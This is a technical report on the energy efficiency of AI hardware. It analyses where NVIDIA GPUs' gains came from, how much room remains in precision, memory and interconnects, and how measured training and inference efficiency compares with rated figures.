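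The architecture figure is the total gain divided by the device gain, so it depends on rough estimates of gate energy. If Frontier's gates used 10 aJ instead of 5 aJ, the device gain would be 100-fold and the architecture gain 416-fold. The architecture figure also includes gains from everything other than the gates, including wires, memory, cooling and software.

Neither the device gain nor the architecture gain is likely to repeat. The industry roadmap projects only about a twofold gain from devices by 2037. The architecture gain includes the move from ordinary processors to GPUs, which supercomputer designers can make only once. If both rates had continued after 2022, the most efficient machine of 2026 would have been about 5.5 times as efficient as Frontier, but the actual leader, KAIROS, is 1.4 times as efficient.

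### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

For AI chips, the most detailed accounting comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the fastest available inference speed of NVIDIA's GPUs over about ten years. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and the H100 performs about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations, counting sparsity. Dally splits this thousandfold gain into four factors:

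| Source | Gain in speed per chip | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16-fold | From 32 bits to 8 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold | One instruction multiplies whole matrices |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | From the 28 nm generation to 5 nm |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | The chip skips weights that are zero |

These gains are per chip, not per joule. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* likewise describes the thousandfold gain as "single GPU performance". The difference matters because newer GPUs draw far more power. At a November 2024 workshop, Dally put the gains since 2012 at 5,000-fold in speed per chip and 1,250-fold in hardware efficiency, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Power per chip must therefore have risen about fourfold.

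The same ratio can be used to roughly convert the earlier breakdown from speed to energy efficiency. If the 2024 chip drew 1,000 W, the K20X drew about 250 W, and the H100 draws 2.8 times as much as the K20X. The thousandfold gain in speed then becomes a gain of about 360-fold in work per joule. Leaving out sparsity halves that to 180-fold. Dividing by the 16-fold contribution of number formats leaves an 11-fold gain in a decade, or 27% a year, close to the lower of Epoch AI's two rates.

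The gains from formats and instructions are hard to separate because NVIDIA introduced low-precision formats together with the circuits that use them. Epoch AI found that, compared with ordinary FP32, chips run about 5 times as fast in TF32 (a 19-bit format for matrix circuits), 8 times as fast in FP16, 13 times in 8-bit integers and 18 times in 4-bit integers. Most of the gain thus came with the matrix circuits, and each later reduction in bits multiplied speed by a smaller factor. Comparisons between formats are approximate because their averages cover different chips.

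### How far precision can still fall

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, the minimum needed to distinguish one value from another.

The gain from those two halvings depends on how energy falls with precision. On a B200, each halving from FP16 to FP4 doubles the operations per joule, so two more at that rate would give a 4-fold gain. If energy falls with the square of the precision, as Ho and colleagues assume, the gain would be 16-fold. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) reports that a small NVIDIA test chip ran 2.3 to 2.5 times as many inferences per joule at 4 bits as at 8. Two further halvings at that rate would give a 5- to 6-fold gain. The chip keeps its running sums at 24 bits in both modes, which is one reason its energy use does not fall with the square of the precision.

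Scale factors also take a growing share of memory as numbers get shorter. They bring NVFP4 to about 4.5 bits per number. With the same blocks of 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number and a 1-bit format 1.5. Going from 4 bits to 1 would therefore cut the data a chip has to move by a factor of 3, not 4. If a network needed more weights to make up for coarser ones, the reduction would be smaller still.

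The same test chip shows that 4 bits is already close to the lowest usable precision. Using 4-bit numbers with a single scale factor for each matrix lowered the language model BERT-Base's accuracy on a reading test by about 80 percentage points. Using a separate factor for every 64 numbers reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 0.7 points. Two image classifiers lost 1.3 and 3.6 points at 4 bits, compared with 0.4 and 0.7 points at 8 bits.

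A better number format can represent values more accurately with the same number of bits. Dally favours logarithmic numbers, which store a value's logarithm. Over the range he plots, rounding to the nearest 4-bit value causes an error of at most 9% with logarithmic numbers, 13% with floating-point numbers and 33% with integers. Multiplying two logarithmic numbers takes only an addition, but adding them is harder because the chip has to convert them first.

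4-bit formats are now common in inference but still the exception in training, where AMD assumes that most operations in 2026 use a 16-bit format. Dally told the 2024 workshop that precision is harder to reduce in training. Neither Blackwell nor Rubin has a floating-point format below FP4, and Epoch AI wrote in its 2026 overview that there is "little or no room to shrink further".

Training could therefore still gain about fourfold or more in energy efficiency by moving from 16 bits to 4. This gain should be counted only in headroom estimates that start from a chip's 16-bit efficiency, because its FP4 efficiency already includes it.

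### Instructions, processes and sparsity

Complex instructions save energy because they do more work for the roughly fixed amount of energy a processor uses to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it needs. In an ordinary processor, this overhead accounts for almost all the energy used. By Dally's figures, one instruction on a phone-class processor takes about 250 pJ, of which a 16-bit addition accounts for 0.032 pJ.

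He puts the overhead for NVIDIA's GPUs at 30 pJ per instruction, using energy figures from an old 45 nm process. The table shows how larger instructions spread that overhead over more operations.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Four products and their sum, 16-bit | 6 pJ | 83% |
| Small matrix product, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 21% |
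| Small matrix product, 8-bit integers | 160 pJ | 16% |

The third instruction uses about one-sixteenth of the total energy of the first for the same arithmetic. By 2024, Dally put the overhead at less than 10%, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at most. He told the workshop that number formats and complex instructions are "largely mined out".

Manufacturing contributed a 2.5-fold gain between 2012 and 2022, or about 10% a year. Dally does not expect much more from smaller transistors, although TSMC promises to cut logic power almost in half between its 3 nm-class process and the one it plans for 2028.

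He expects the next gains to come from sparsity. Current GPUs can skip two weights in every four. Skipping three would double the gain on networks that tolerate it, and chips could also skip zeros among the values that pass between layers. But tracking the zeros uses energy, and according to the workshop proceedings, effective hardware for sparse matrices needs more research. Sparsity also doesn't reduce the energy of each remaining operation, so it doesn't improve efficiency measured in dense FLOP/J.

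Energy efficiency would improve about 18-fold if two more halvings of precision together gave a 4-fold gain, eliminating instruction overhead 1.1-fold, new processes 2-fold and sparsity another 2-fold. Without sparsity, the gain would be about 9-fold. Most of the gain depends on networks working at 1 bit. Yet Dally ended his talk on energy efficiency by saying that "several orders of magnitude" remain, though progress is getting harder.

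He did not calculate that figure. Any gain on that scale would have to come largely from moving data less, which he does not list separately among his four factors. Dally estimates that an addition takes about 1 fJ per bit, reading a small on-chip memory 50 fJ per bit, and moving data across the chip 100 fJ per bit for each millimetre. Moving a bit 10 micrometres therefore takes as much energy as adding it, and a 48 mm round trip across a GPU takes 4.8 pJ, or 4,800 times as much. Chips that keep numbers close to where they use them could avoid much of this energy use, but the history of GPUs does not show how much.

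### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff forecast how much specialized chips could still improve once transistors stopped shrinking. They divided each chip's total gain by the gain they expected from its transistors alone, and called the result the chip specialization return. To estimate the transistors' part, they built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs.

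Between 2012 and 2016, the speed of Bitcoin mining chips per unit of chip area rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a 307-fold gain, which left a specialization return of only 1.7. For graphics on GPUs, energy efficiency in five benchmarks from three games rose between 4.7- and 7.5-fold over about six years, but the specialization return was only between 1.0 and 1.5. For neural networks on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found returns of up to 6-fold. These returns were higher because researchers were still discovering better designs.

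They then plotted the best chips' efficiency against their transistors' potential and extended the trend to 5 nm, which they took to be the last CMOS generation. They fitted both a straight line and a flatter logarithmic curve, which give the two ends of each range.

| Application | Remaining gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 2.7- to 3.5-fold |
| Graphics on GPUs | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
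| Video decoding | 1.2- to 14-fold |
| Bitcoin mining | 1.4- to 5-fold |

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's forecast failed as a limit for AI hardware in general. It put the ceiling for neural networks on FPGAs at 86 to 112 billion operations per joule. The H100, made in a 5 nm-class process, has a rated FP16 efficiency 13 to 16 times as high. The comparison favors the GPU because its figure is a rated peak, while the FPGA figures come from running networks, but this difference is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had observed that switching to a new type of chip brings a large one-time gain, but their projection assumed no such switch. They also warned that neural networks were hard to predict from only four years of data. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips, so 5 nm was not the last generation.

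The paper's range fits much better within one type of chip and one number format. The A100 achieved 0.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP16, about a third of the B200's efficiency. Rubin, which came six years later and uses a process at least one generation beyond 5 nm, is 2.2 to 2.9 times as efficient as the A100 in FP16. The agreement is partly luck, since the range was for FPGAs. In FP4, however, Rubin performs 20 to 25 times as many operations per joule as the A100 does in FP16, and most of that difference comes from the shorter format and the silicon NVIDIA devotes to it.

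## Measurements of GPUs running AI models

A GPU reaches its rated efficiency only if its multipliers are busy in every clock cycle. GPUs achieve roughly a fifth to a quarter of their rated efficiency when training large models, and less than a hundredth when writing text for a few users at a time. The difference depends mostly on how many calculations a GPU does with each number it fetches from memory.

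### Data reuse and batching

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A GPU can process all of a prompt's tokens together, so it can use each weight it fetches for the whole prompt. But it has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Fetching an 8-bit weight from external memory takes about 40 pJ, at about 5 pJ per bit. The multiply-accumulate that uses the weight takes about 0.25 pJ in a modern circuit. When a GPU generates text for a single user, it uses each fetched weight once, so the fetch takes about 160 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Batching serves several users in the same step, so they share each fetch. With 16 users, the fetch takes 2.5 pJ per multiply-accumulate, which is ten times the energy of the arithmetic. It takes 160 users for the fetch energy per multiply-accumulate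 to fall to that of the arithmetic.

Keeping the multipliers busy takes even more reuse. The B200's memory delivers at most 8 TB per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At its rated speed of 4.5 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second, the chip has to use each 8-bit weight it fetches in about 280 multiply-accumulates. With less reuse, the GPU keeps drawing power while the multipliers wait for data.

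Batching usually doesn't reduce the memory traffic from reading the KV cache. This cache stores numbers called keys and values for each token of a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every step. Each user has a separate cache, which the GPU normally reads in full for every new token, however many other users it is serving. The cache grows with the conversation, so long conversations need more traffic per token and leave room in memory for fewer users.

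### A small model on one GPU

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) compares the energy a GPU uses per token with the energy needed for the arithmetic alone. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for small language models, so they have a commercial interest in finding a large gap.

They started with a standard circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit floating-point (FP8) numbers per clock cycle and adds the products in a 16-bit format. They laid out its transistors and wires for a 5 nm-class process, then simulated every gate on data from a real model. The simulation included glitches, the false transitions a signal makes before it settles. Each multiply-accumulate took 246 fJ.

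The test model, Qwen3-1.7B, is a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Generating one token takes one multiply-accumulate for each of about 1.72 billion weights. After 16,384 tokens of earlier text, comparing the new token with the cached keys and combining the cached values takes another 1.88 billion. At 246 fJ each, the total of 3.60 billion multiply-accumulates uses 0.89 mJ, which is the minimum energy for the arithmetic with that model, context length and circuit.

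In October 2026 they ran the same model in FP8 on one B300, using the popular serving program vLLM in its standard configuration. They measured the GPU's power only while it generated text, excluding prompt processing.

| Users | Time between a user's tokens | GPU power | Energy per token | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 461 W | 994 mJ | 1,120 |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 623 W | 459 mJ | 518 |
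| 12 | 5.35 ms | 810 W | 361 mJ | 407 |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 869 W | 347 mJ | 391 |

With 16 users, each token took about a third as much energy as with one, but each user waited three times as long for each token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa therefore prefer judging chips by energy multiplied by waiting time, which barely changed between one user and 16. That measure matters to a company selling fast responses, but only the energy matters for estimating FLOP/J.

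The measurements suggest two causes for the gap. The time per step is close to 1.8 ms plus 0.28 ms for each user. Most of the 0.28 ms is memory traffic, since reading one user's 1.9 GB cache takes 0.23 ms at the B300's full bandwidth. Reading the 2 GB of weights accounts for 0.25 ms of the fixed 1.8 ms, which leaves about 1.6 ms per step that memory traffic does not explain.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of those 1.6 ms to the layers of software and programmable hardware between the model and the multipliers. The GPU has to launch a long chain of small programs, decode their instructions, and pad small calculations to fill circuits designed for larger ones. They infer this because the delay is the same for any number of users, but they did not profile the software. A second test also supports this explanation. When they served seven models to a single user with short prompts,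 the smallest ran only about three times as fast as the largest, although it was a sixteenth of the size.

The share of time a GPU spends waiting for memory can differ from the share of energy that memory uses. At 5 pJ per bit, memory reads use about 160 of the 994 mJ per token with one user and about 80 of the 347 mJ with 16 users. The GPU uses much of the remaining energy while its multipliers are mostly idle. With one user, the B300 ran at less than 0.1% of its rated FP8 speed but drew 461 W.

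Adding more users would not close the gap at this context length. The straight line implies that each token takes at least 0.28 ms of the GPU's time, even if an unlimited number of users share the fixed part of each step. At 869 W, that is 243 mJ per token, still about 270 times the floor.

The choice of model and software makes the gap larger than it has to be. Manohararajah and Thangarasa say hand-tuned software would roughly halve it, to a factor of about 200 with 16 users and 560 with one. vLLM is already one of the better options. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that on four H100s, vLLM and another optimized program used 25 to 40% less energy per token than a basic one. But vLLM stores the cache in 16 bits by default, and an 8-bit cache would halve the largest part of the traffic, if it didn't make the model's output much worse. A B300 is also meant for much larger models, and with Qwen3-4B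 and 16 users, the gap fell to a factor of 222.

Exstill has designed but not built two chips around the 1.7-billion-weight size. Both would keep the weights and all conversations on the die. The first would run Qwen3-1.7B unchanged for one user at 3.0 mJ per token, or 3.4 times the floor. For the second, Exstill redesigned the model together with the chip and required the new model to predict text as accurately as Qwen3-1.7B. This chip would serve twelve users at 0.52 mJ per token, 1.8 times the new model's floor of 0.29 mJ. Both energy estimates are based on simulated circuits. Exstill hasn't disclosed how the chips store and read data or how it changed the model, so outsiders cannot check the estimates.

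The floor of 246 fJ per multiply-accumulate is not a physical limit. It works out to 123 fJ per 8-bit operation, which is about four times Frank and Edwards's rough practical limit of 29 fJ and about 145 times Ho and colleagues' central value.

### The same comparison at rated speed

The energy use of a GPU running at its rated speed is much closer to that of the arithmetic alone. The next table shows the energy each whole chip uses per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, at rated speed and power, divided by the 246 fJ that Exstill's circuit uses.

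| GPU | Energy per 8-bit multiply-accumulate | Multiple of 246 fJ |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.71 pJ | 2.9 |
| B200 | 0.44 to 0.48 pJ | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| B300 in a rack | 0.56 pJ | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 0.21 to 0.26 pJ | 0.8 to 1.1 |

The B200's figure is within about a factor of two, even though it includes memory, control circuits and everything else on the GPU. Rubin uses about as much energy for the whole chip as Exstill's circuit uses for the arithmetic, which is possible because Rubin has a newer manufacturing process and different multipliers. Programmability alone therefore doesn't make a GPU use hundreds of times more energy than its arithmetic does. The multiples of 391 to 1,120 apply to a GPU that spends nearly all its time on something other than arithmetic.

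This argument relies on data-sheet speeds, which no real workload sustains. Measurements of training and large-scale serving show how much of the rated efficiency GPUs achieve in practice.

### Large training runs

Training reuses data far more than generating text does, because the GPUs process many complete texts at once. Engineers measure training performance by model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the number of operations the model requires per second divided by the number the GPUs could perform at their rated speed.

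Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found that training on several large internal clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the 35 to 50% they consider healthy (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*). Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their utilization at the time, and some of those reports were wrong. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54% because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual part of the model, while the chips' counters showed 26%.

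To avoid such errors, Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active by the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. Clock speed matters because a GPU lowers it near its power or temperature limit. Their measure also includes wasted operations, such as multiplying the zeros that pad a matrix to a convenient size. For large matrices with well-chosen dimensions, padding increased the number of operations by only 2 to 3% on average, so it explains little of the shortfall.

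Other training runs give similar results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports utilization of 21% of the B300's 16-bit peak during steady training, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) covers runs that used NVIDIA's training software to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. Each H100 performed 368 trillion operations per second, each B200 in a rack 1,048 trillion, and each B300 in a rack 1,233 trillion, which are 19, 21 and 24% of the chips' rated FP8 speeds. The H100's speed was 37% of its 16-bit peak, so a utilization figure means little without the number format it is based on.

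Efficiency falls less than utilization does, because an underused GPU draws less power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from a cloud company. Even the most demanding training workloads averaged no more than 76% of the server's 10.2 kW rating. Estimates that assumed the rated power were off by 27 to 37%.

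To find what share of its rated efficiency a machine achieves, divide its utilization by the share of its rated power that it draws. A machine at 20% utilization that draws 76% of its rated power achieves 26% of its rated efficiency. If eight H100s trained DeepSeek-V3 at the measured speed while their server drew 76% of its rated power, the whole server would perform 3.8 × 10^11 FLOP/J. AMD's example for its 2024 racks works out to about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/J, including the rack's network equipment.

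Better utilization could therefore improve training efficiency without changing the chip, but only to a limited extent. Raising utilization from 20 to 50% would make each GPU do 2.5 times as much work. If power also rose from 76 to 100% of the GPU's rated power, it would do 1.9 times as much work per joule. Headroom estimates that start from rated efficiency already assume the chip is fully used, so this gain cannot be added to them.

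### Serving large models

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) reports the most extensive measurements of serving, covering 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100s and B200s. One B200 running Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in a 16-bit format used 0.151 J per token of conversation when serving up to 512 requests at once. Writing a token takes about 64 billion operations, so the GPU achieved 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP/J, about 19% of its rated 16-bit efficiency. The true share is somewhat higher because the energy figure includes reading the prompts and the operation count does not.

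A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens and more energy per token. On difficult problems, answers averaged 7,035 tokens, compared with 627 in conversation. The longer answers' caches took up so much memory that the B200 could serve only 128 requests at once, and energy per token doubled to 0.312 J. An average answer used 2,192 J, compared with 95 J in conversation.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tracked this effect within single answers from four reasoning models. Tokens near the end of very long outputs took 2.0–4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning. As the caches filled the memory, the number of answers in progress fell to 19–37% of its initial level, while GPU power stayed at 78–94%.

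They also ran seven configurations on eight H100s with a single request at a time. Energy per token was 6.6 times as high on average as with full batches, because the GPUs generated tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only 1.5 times less power. A 70-billion-weight model used 33 J per token. Exstill's circuit would need about 17 mJ for the same number of multiply-accumulates, about 1,900 times less, so the gap can be very large for large models as well as small ones.

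The next table puts these results on one scale. The last column compares every result with 246 fJ per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, although the 32- and 70-billion-weight models ran in 16-bit formats, which take two to four times as much energy. The training rows assume full rated power, so they slightly understate efficiency.

| Work | GPU | Efficiency (10^9 FLOP/J) | Share of rated efficiency | Multiple of 246 fJ |
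|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 530 | 19% | 15 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | B200 in a rack | 870 | 21% | 9 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | B300 in a rack | 880 | 24% | 9 |
| Conversation, 32 billion weights, 512 requests | B200 | 420 | 19% | 19 |
| Reasoning, 32 billion weights, 128 requests | B200 | 210 | 9% | 40 |
| Writing, 1.7 billion weights, 16 users | B300 | 21 | 0.6% | 391 |
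| Writing, 1.7 billion weights, 1 user | B300 | 7 | 0.2% | 1,120 |
| Writing, 70 billion weights, 1 user | eight H100s | 4 | 0.3% | 1,900 |

Training and well-batched conversation use at most about 10 to 20 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, and the ratio reaches hundreds or thousands only when few users share each fetch of the weights. This distinction is less clear for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, so it needs a batch about 11 times as large to reuse each weight as often as a model that uses all of them. Yang and Armour measured roughly 3 J per token for Qwen3-235B on eight fully loaded H100s. That is about 550 times the energy of the arithmetic needed to write a token, although some of the 3 J was used to read prompts.

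Batching also saves less when the GPU spends most of its energy on prompts. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared batches of 16 requests with single requests, all with ten-token answers. Batching reduced energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token contexts but only 1.2-fold with 4,000-token contexts. This is probably because the GPU already reuses each weight thousands of times when it processes a long prompt.

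Improvements in rated efficiency carry over to some AI tasks more than others. When Chung and colleagues compared chips at the same response speed, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 for language models. This 1.5-fold efficiency gain is close to the 1.6-fold gain in rated 16-bit efficiency. The median energy saving was 15% for image generation and 4% for video generation.

Lower precision improves GPUs' measured energy efficiency much less than their rated efficiency. FP8 doubles a GPU's rated efficiency compared with 16-bit formats, but Yang and Armour found that it reduced energy use by only 27% on average, a 1.4-fold efficiency gain, with no measurable loss in test scores. In tests by Chung and colleagues, FP8 used a median of 11% less energy with batches of 65 to 256, and 30% more with batches of 8 to 16. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and faster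 arithmetic helps little when a GPU is already waiting for data. The estimated future gains from 4-bit and smaller formats therefore apply in full only to workloads that keep the multipliers busy.

These measurements mostly cover the GPU and its memory. Yang and Armour cite production data from Google in which the total energy for serving, including other server parts, idle machines and the building, was about 1.7 times that of the active AI chips. They also show that a comparison can reverse depending on which parts are counted. NVIDIA's small GB10 chip seemed to use 39% less energy than a workstation GPU when they counted only the GB10's processor. It used 3% more when they included its memory and the rest of the package, as they had for the workstation GPU.

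### The outlook for memory

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, and the energy efficiency of memory access has also improved more slowly than that of arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a 2021 comparison by Google engineers, in which arithmetic took 2.1 to 4.3 times less energy on 7 nm chips than on 45 nm chips, but accessing external memory over a conventional interface took the same amount.

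The gain in memory came from packaging instead. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory dies right beside the processor, so data travel a much shorter distance. Ma and Patterson report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the first generation, in 2013, delivered 128 GB per second per stack, and that HBM4, introduced in 2026, delivers up to 2,048. At a constant energy per bit, a stack's power would have risen 16-fold, so each generation has to use less energy per bit to limit its power.

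Ma and Patterson, of Google, give approximate power and bandwidth figures for several kinds of memory. Dividing power by bandwidth gives the energy per bit. An HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 GB per second at 40 W uses about 3.1 pJ per bit. Ho and colleagues gave 5 pJ for DRAM in general, which is 1.6 times as much, but the two figures come from different sources and do not establish a trend. The table's last column gives the number of multiply-accumulates that would use as much energy as fetching one 8-bit weight, again assuming 246 fJ per multiply-accumulate.

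| Memory | Energy per bit | Fetching an 8-bit weight | Equivalent multiply-accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, used in ordinary servers | 29 pJ | 235 pJ | 960 |
| LPDDR5, a low-power type | 7.4 pJ | 59 pJ | 240 |
| DRAM value from Ho and colleagues | 5 pJ | 40 pJ | 160 |
| HBM4 | 3.1 pJ | 24 pJ | 100 |
| HBM4 with processing in its base | 1.0 to 1.5 pJ | 8 to 12 pJ | 30 to 50 |

The last row describes a proposal to put the arithmetic circuits into the die at the bottom of the memory stack. Ma and Patterson expect this to reduce power 2- to 3-fold at the same bandwidth, because data would travel a shorter distance. Wider connections between stacked memory and logic could save more. The main obstacle is heat, since a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly and at a low voltage, which would suit the writing phase because that phase needs little arithmetic.

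Circuits inside the memory dies could deliver 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But a program would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data, and Ma and Patterson consider this too difficult for large language models. They also discuss stacks of flash memory, which would hold about ten times as much data as HBM but use up to twice the energy per bit. Any energy saving would therefore have to come from needing fewer chips.

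Even with the better memory stacks, small models with long conversations would use far more energy than the arithmetic floor. In Exstill's test with 16 users, the memory reads for one token would take about 49 mJ with HBM4 and 16 to 25 mJ with arithmetic in the base die. The lower range is still about 20 to 30 times the arithmetic floor, without counting any other part of the chip. Closing the gap further would require either shrinking the cache or keeping the weights and caches on the processor.

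Memory also limits how much a GPU can gain from more efficient arithmetic. Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, which at 40 W each would draw 320 W, or 14 to 18% of the GPU's rating. If everything else in the GPU became ten times as efficient and memory traffic per operation stayed the same, the whole GPU would become only about four times as efficient. Larger gains would require using each fetched number more times, as well as better transistors.

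### Links between chips

Large models need several chips, and sending a bit from one chip to another takes 1 to 10 pJ, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. A slow link also wastes energy by making the GPU wait. Yang and Armour ran two models too large for one GPU's memory, with 57% of one model's weights and 91% of the other's in the memory of an attached CPU. The GPU and its memory used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as the trend for models that fit would predict. Their power fell to 200 to 250 W, but the runs took 7 to 19 times as long.

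Optical links could reduce the energy of sending data between servers and racks. Electrical signals weaken quickly over distance, while light in a fibre loses little within a data centre, but the lasers and signal-converting circuits use energy at any distance. In Epoch AI's breakdown, network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers draw 9% of a data centre's power, so eliminating all of that power use would make the site only about 1.1 times as efficient. Optical links inside servers could add to that saving, because links between neighbouring GPUs count towards the servers' share.

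Ma and Patterson consider a link's delay more important than its bandwidth when a model writes text, because the chips exchange many small messages. They recommend network layouts with fewer intermediate stops and switches that combine data along the way. Both would shorten the time in which GPUs draw power without doing arithmetic, even if the energy per transmitted bit stayed the same.

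## Chips and circuits built for efficiency

NVIDIA has built a small test chip that performs about 8 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as a B300 running at its rated speed. That is about one-fiftieth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but it was measured on a working chip from the same 5 nm class as the H100. The chip is efficient because it runs at a low voltage and a slow clock speed and performs only a narrow task. GPU owners could get some of the same savings today but mostly choose not to.

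### Trading speed for energy

Lowering the supply voltage reduces switching energy, which is proportional to the square of that voltage. It also slows the chip, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. In a common approximation, a gate's delay is proportional to V/(V − V_t)^a, where V is the supply voltage, V_t is the threshold voltage, and a is between 1 and 2.

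With a threshold voltage of 0.35 V and an exponent of 1.5, lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.45 V would cut switching energy 2.4-fold and make the chip 4.2 times slower. Lowering it further to 0.40 V would cut switching energy by only another 21% and slow the chip by another factor of 2.5. Engineers call operation in this voltage range near-threshold computing. At still lower voltages, leakage soon cancels the saving.

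NVIDIA's test chip runs at 0.46 to 1.05 V, with clock speeds from 152 to 1,760 MHz. The conference paper that introduced it, *A 17–95.6 TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator*, gives its efficiency range in the title. If the chip is most efficient at its lowest voltage and least efficient at its highest, going from the highest to the lowest raises efficiency 5.6-fold. This is close to the 5.2-fold gain expected if energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage. The same change makes the clock 11.6 times slower.

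An older research chip for 8-bit inference, made in a 16 nm process, shows much the same trade-off between energy and speed. Lowering its voltage from 1.2 to 0.41 V cut its energy per operation tenfold, from 1.04 to 0.105 pJ, but slowed its clock 12-fold.

### What slower GPUs save

GPU owners can make this trade in two ways. They can limit the clock speed, and the hardware then lowers the voltage where it can. Or they can cap the power, and the GPU then slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed the cap.

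Power caps save a moderate amount of energy when the arithmetic circuits are busy. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, had H100s and H200s multiply large matrices of 64-bit numbers under caps from 200 to 700 W. Above 500 W, each additional 100 W made the GPUs only about 10% faster. Capping them at 500 W instead of 700 W therefore reduces their speed by 17% and makes them about 1.16 times as efficient.

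The next table uses language-model speeds from *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), which tested Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on H100s. The efficiency columns assume that the GPU always draws as much power as its cap allows. If it drew less than 700 W with the cap at 700 W, the true gains are smaller.

| Power cap | Inference speed | Inference efficiency | Training speed | Training efficiency |
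|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 600 W | 98% | 1.15 | | |
| 500 W | 93% | 1.3 | | |
| 400 W | 84% | 1.5 | 82% | 1.4 |
| 300 W | 67% | 1.6 | | |
| 200 W | 36% | 1.25 | 32% | 1.1 |

Efficiency peaks at a power limit of 300 W for inference and 400 W for training, and falls at lower limits. One reason is that external memory keeps running at its normal speed. In the matrix test, the H100's memory drew 100 to 110 W, about half of a 200 W limit, so the processor had to slow down drastically to stay within the rest. The H200, whose faster memory draws more power, kept only 65% of its training speed at 400 W.

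Older GPUs gave similar results. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes one study in which power caps reduced the energy use of LLaMA-65B by 22 to 24% and its performance by 5 to 8%. In another, capping A100s at 175 W instead of 250 W saved 23% of the energy.

Power caps often have no effect when a model is writing text, because the GPU draws too little power to reach them. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with about 4 billion weights on an H200 rated at 700 W. When the GPU served one user, or wrote up to about 1,000 tokens each for as many as 32 users, it drew 147 to 292 W, and caps between 280 and 700 W changed its speed by less than 3%. Power reached the caps only when the GPU wrote long outputs for many users, and a 280 W cap then cut the speed of some models by as much as 44%.

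Lowering the clock speed worked better. For outputs of up to 4,000 tokens, Ma and colleagues saved 20 to 32% of the energy, usually with very little loss of speed, by running the processor well below its normal 1,980 MHz. Running at 1,980 MHz instead of 1,590 MHz used about 9% more power but made the median test less than 0.1% faster. However, cutting the clock speed to a fifth lowered power by only about a third, because much of the GPU's power use does not depend on clock speed.

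Part of this saving came from slow software. Ma and colleagues used a mode of vLLM in which the CPU launches every small program on the GPU separately, and with outputs of 1,000 tokens the GPU was idle more than half of the time. At a lower clock, the programs took longer and filled the idle time. Software that removed the idle time would make the GPU faster and reduce the energy saved by lowering the clock.

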